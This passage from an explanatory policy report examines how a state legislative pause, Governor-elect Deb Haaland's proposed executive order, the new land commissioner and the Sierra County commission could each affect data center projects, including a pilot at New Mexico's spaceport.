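A state pause would not automatically cancel the county's, because both governments can refuse to approve the same project. Permanent state rules are a greater risk to the county. If legislators let any data center that met the state's standards go ahead, a stricter county rule might conflict with state law, as Mora County's oil and gas ban did. A clause protecting stricter local rules would avoid this problem.

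Salas reports in *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session* that Rubio told the committee it was time to "pump the brakes" and called Project Jupiter "exactly the example of why this state needs a moratorium". Rubio objected mainly to a lack of transparency and accountability. Legislators could require companies to disclose more without stopping construction, but a developer might then win approval before the new requirements took effect.

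U.S. Representative Teresa Leger Fernández also supports a state pause, although she has no vote in the Legislature. She wants companies to prove first that they can protect the state's water, keep their electricity costs off families' bills and bring jobs to local communities (Jones (2026), in *U.S. Rep. Teresa Leger Fernández wants New Mexico to hit pause*). That approach would have helped Sierra County's residents in July, when they had to argue about the spaceport project without any figures for its water use.

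Searchlight New Mexico reported that State Senator Jay Block, a Republican from Rio Rancho, asked the sponsors about lost investment, jobs and taxes. Developers can choose other states, so New Mexico could well lose some projects during a pause. But the tax loss might be smaller than it sounds, because local governments waived property tax for both Meta's data center and Project Jupiter. Much of the tax at stake would come from construction.

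New Mexico energy leaders told legislators in July that data centers could help modernize an outdated electric grid and meet renewable energy goals (Bowling (2026), in *Data centers could modernize NM's electric grid, energy leaders say*). A large customer can pay for lines and power plants that other customers also use. News From The States reported that one speaker discussed ways to protect households from higher costs, including exit fees for customers that leave early. But data centers improve the grid only if they connect to it, and Project Jupiter's developers planned to generate their own power.

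The sponsors want to pair the moratorium with a bill on microgrids. Critics say the last-minute amendment on microgrids that legislators passed in 2025 made an "end run around public regulation" for Project Jupiter, according to Guzmán (2026), in *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data*. The 2027 bill may resemble Senate Bill 235, which Senator Jeff Steinborn, a Las Cruces Democrat, introduced in 2026. The New Mexico Senate's *The Second Session of the 57th Legislature* describes three provisions:

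- State regulators would begin writing a renewable energy requirement for microgrids by July 1, 2027. It would rise over time until microgrids were free of carbon emissions by 2045.
- Utilities could not raise customers' bills to pay for microgrid power plants.
- Microgrids would report their total energy, renewable energy and water use every year.

The reporting requirement would be the most useful one for Sierra County if it applied to a project as small as the pilot. Residents could then check a developer's claims about water against actual use, but only after the data center had run for a year.

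Steinborn's bill passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House, according to *New Mexico lawmakers announce proposed statewide moratorium on data centers* (Goldberg, 2026). The proposed statewide moratorium could stall the same way, but the 2026 session lasted only 30 days and legislators needed the governor's permission to consider Steinborn's bill. In 2027 they will have twice as long and won't need permission.

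House Speaker Javier Martínez can move a bill quickly or leave it in committee (Hendricks, 2026, *Haaland won the election. Now, how will she govern?*). The Senate agenda under the new majority leader, Linda Trujillo, will almost certainly include data centers, according to Johnson (2026) in *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation*. If a moratorium passes, it will take effect 90 days after the session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to start it immediately.

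### The governor

Democrat Deb Haaland, a former U.S. interior secretary, won the governor's race on November 3, beating Republican Gregg Hull by 14 points. In July she said she supported a pause on new data centers while state leaders wrote regulations, News From The States reported. She is therefore unlikely to veto such a pause if the Legislature passes one.

Haaland also said on September 17 that she would sign an executive order as soon as she took office to pause new large-scale data center proposals while legislators write the rules, according to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico Dem governor nominee Haaland announces data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order could cover the months before a new law took effect.

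News reports differ on how much Haaland meant to stop. Buffalo's Fire's *Deb Haaland backs data center moratorium on 'day one' if elected* (2026) describes a pause on "data center construction and development", which could include Project Jupiter. But Jones (2026), in *Haaland's eight-point plan takes aim at New Mexico's data center boom*, and Source New Mexico both report that she was referring to new large-scale projects. She probably does not intend to halt a campus already under construction.

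Source New Mexico reports that Haaland hopes the Legislature will adopt requirements including closed-loop cooling, renewable power built by the developer, limits on noise and light, and priority for New Mexicans in hiring for union jobs. She would also ban non-disclosure agreements and require developers to post decommissioning bonds, which pay to remove a facility if its owner abandons it. Companies would have to exceed these standards to qualify for state business incentives.

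Bak's pilot would do fairly well under some of these rules because it would have a closed loop. But its 50 acres of solar panels could supply only about a third of its electricity, so a rule that developers build all of their own renewable supply would require him to find more land. A decommissioning bond would protect the spaceport's landlord if Bak left another project unfinished, but would also add to the cost of a small demonstration.

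Source New Mexico reported that Haaland also had to defend taking money from a data center company. The donation doesn't show that the company influenced her plan, which would make building data centers in New Mexico slower and more expensive. Any exemptions in the executive order will be better evidence of whether she favors particular companies.

#### What an executive order could reach

A New Mexico governor directs the executive departments but cannot make law. Haaland could tell the environment department to pause the permits it has discretion over, much as New York's governor did, and tell the economic development department to withhold incentives. Both steps would make a large project harder to build.

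Haaland would have less freedom where a statute requires a department to act on an application. In *New Energy Economy v. Martinez* (2011), the state Supreme Court ruled against Governor Susana Martinez after her administration blocked publication of environmental rules that had already won approval. A developer could cite that case if Haaland's order stopped a department from doing what the law required.

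An executive order also probably could not stop counties from approving data centers. The *Executive Orders* page of the New Mexico Governor's Office lists a 2026 drought order "urging" local governments to restrict water use, which suggests that the outgoing governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, did not think she could require them to. Haaland also could not order the State Land Office to refuse a sublease, because the land commissioner is elected separately.

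At the spaceport, though, Haaland may not need an executive order. The governor appoints six of the Spaceport Authority's seven voting board members, and the seventh is a member of the governor's cabinet or a designee. The authority has to apply for any sublease, so a board that didn't want a data center could end the project by not applying. Haaland might not control the board right away, because her nominees need the Senate's consent and current members may have time left in their terms.

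A governor can also easily undo an executive order, as Lujan Grisham did in 2026 when she rescinded one from 2011. Haaland could end her pause as soon as the Legislature passed regulations, even if Sierra County's moratorium had months left. If the Legislature passed nothing, her pause could continue past January 2028.

### The land commissioner

Democrat Juan de Jesus Sanchez III will succeed Garcia Richard as Commissioner of Public Lands. He won the November election after pledging to add rules for data centers (Beckett, 2026, *Sanchez Wins New Mexico Land Commissioner Race*).

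Those two pledges could lead to different outcomes at the spaceport. Rules usually set conditions for approval, so Sanchez may be willing to allow a data center on trust land if it meets his standards. Garcia Richard said in her September 3 letter that she would not approve any. Her letter does not bind him, and he could reverse her decision, keep it or write a general policy.

The State Land Office's leasing rule lets the commissioner adopt restrictions from local land use rules, so he could also refuse any data center sublease at the spaceport while the county's moratorium was in force. Putting that condition in the lease with the Spaceport Authority could make it outlast his time in office, because the next commissioner would find it harder to drop than a condition in a policy statement.

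This matters only once the authority submits a sublease for approval. McLaughlin has said that any new talks with Bak would wait until the applicable moratorium expired, so Sanchez might not have to decide on Aetherion before 2028, though another company could come forward sooner.

Garcia Richard, who was Haaland's running mate, will become lieutenant governor. She will preside over the Senate and can break tied votes, but she will have no say over subleases.

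### The county commission

Two of the three commissioners can repeal, extend or rewrite the moratorium. Some participants in the closed August meeting expected the November election to make the county less receptive to data centers, but it is unclear whether the election changed the board's position. The July vote was unanimous, so a single new commissioner who opposed the moratorium would need to persuade one of the others to end it.

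The promised studies are the more urgent problem. County budgets in New Mexico run from July to June, so if the commissioners wait for the next budget to pay for a groundwater study, they will have less than seven months to hire someone, get the results and write rules. They could save time by relying on the state's work, as their resolution allows, but a state study would be of limited use if it did not measure Sierra County's aquifers.

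If the studies aren't ready, the commissioners could extend the moratorium with another resolution. They would need to list the extension clearly on the agenda, but they wouldn't need to publish notice in a newspaper. A six-month extension would bring the total to two years. A second 18 months would bring it to 36 months, longer than the 32-month pause at Lake Tahoe that the U.S. Supreme Court considered. The county would have trouble justifying that much delay if it had done little in the first 18 months.

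Replacing the resolution with an ordinance would take more work but could give the county enforceable rules. The commissioners could require closed-loop cooling, limit total water use and make developers pay for removing an abandoned data center. An ordinance could also define "data center" so that the rules wouldn't cover hospitals and telephone companies. It could apply to private land outside the towns, where the current resolution does the least to stop a developer who needs no help from the county. At the spaceport, the county would still need help from the Legislature or the land commissioner.

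The usual notice and waiting periods add up to at least 44 days, but the commissioners would need to start well before December 2027 because they would also have to draft the rules, hear from the public and perhaps change the text. They might also want to wait until the 2027 legislative session ends in March, to avoid conflicting with a new state law.

The commissioners could also let the moratorium lapse. County officials could then approve or support data centers again, but they wouldn't have to. A developer who wanted industrial revenue bonds, for example, would still have to persuade a majority of the board. A developer who needed nothing from the county would be in much the same position as before July 2026, unless the state had acted by then.
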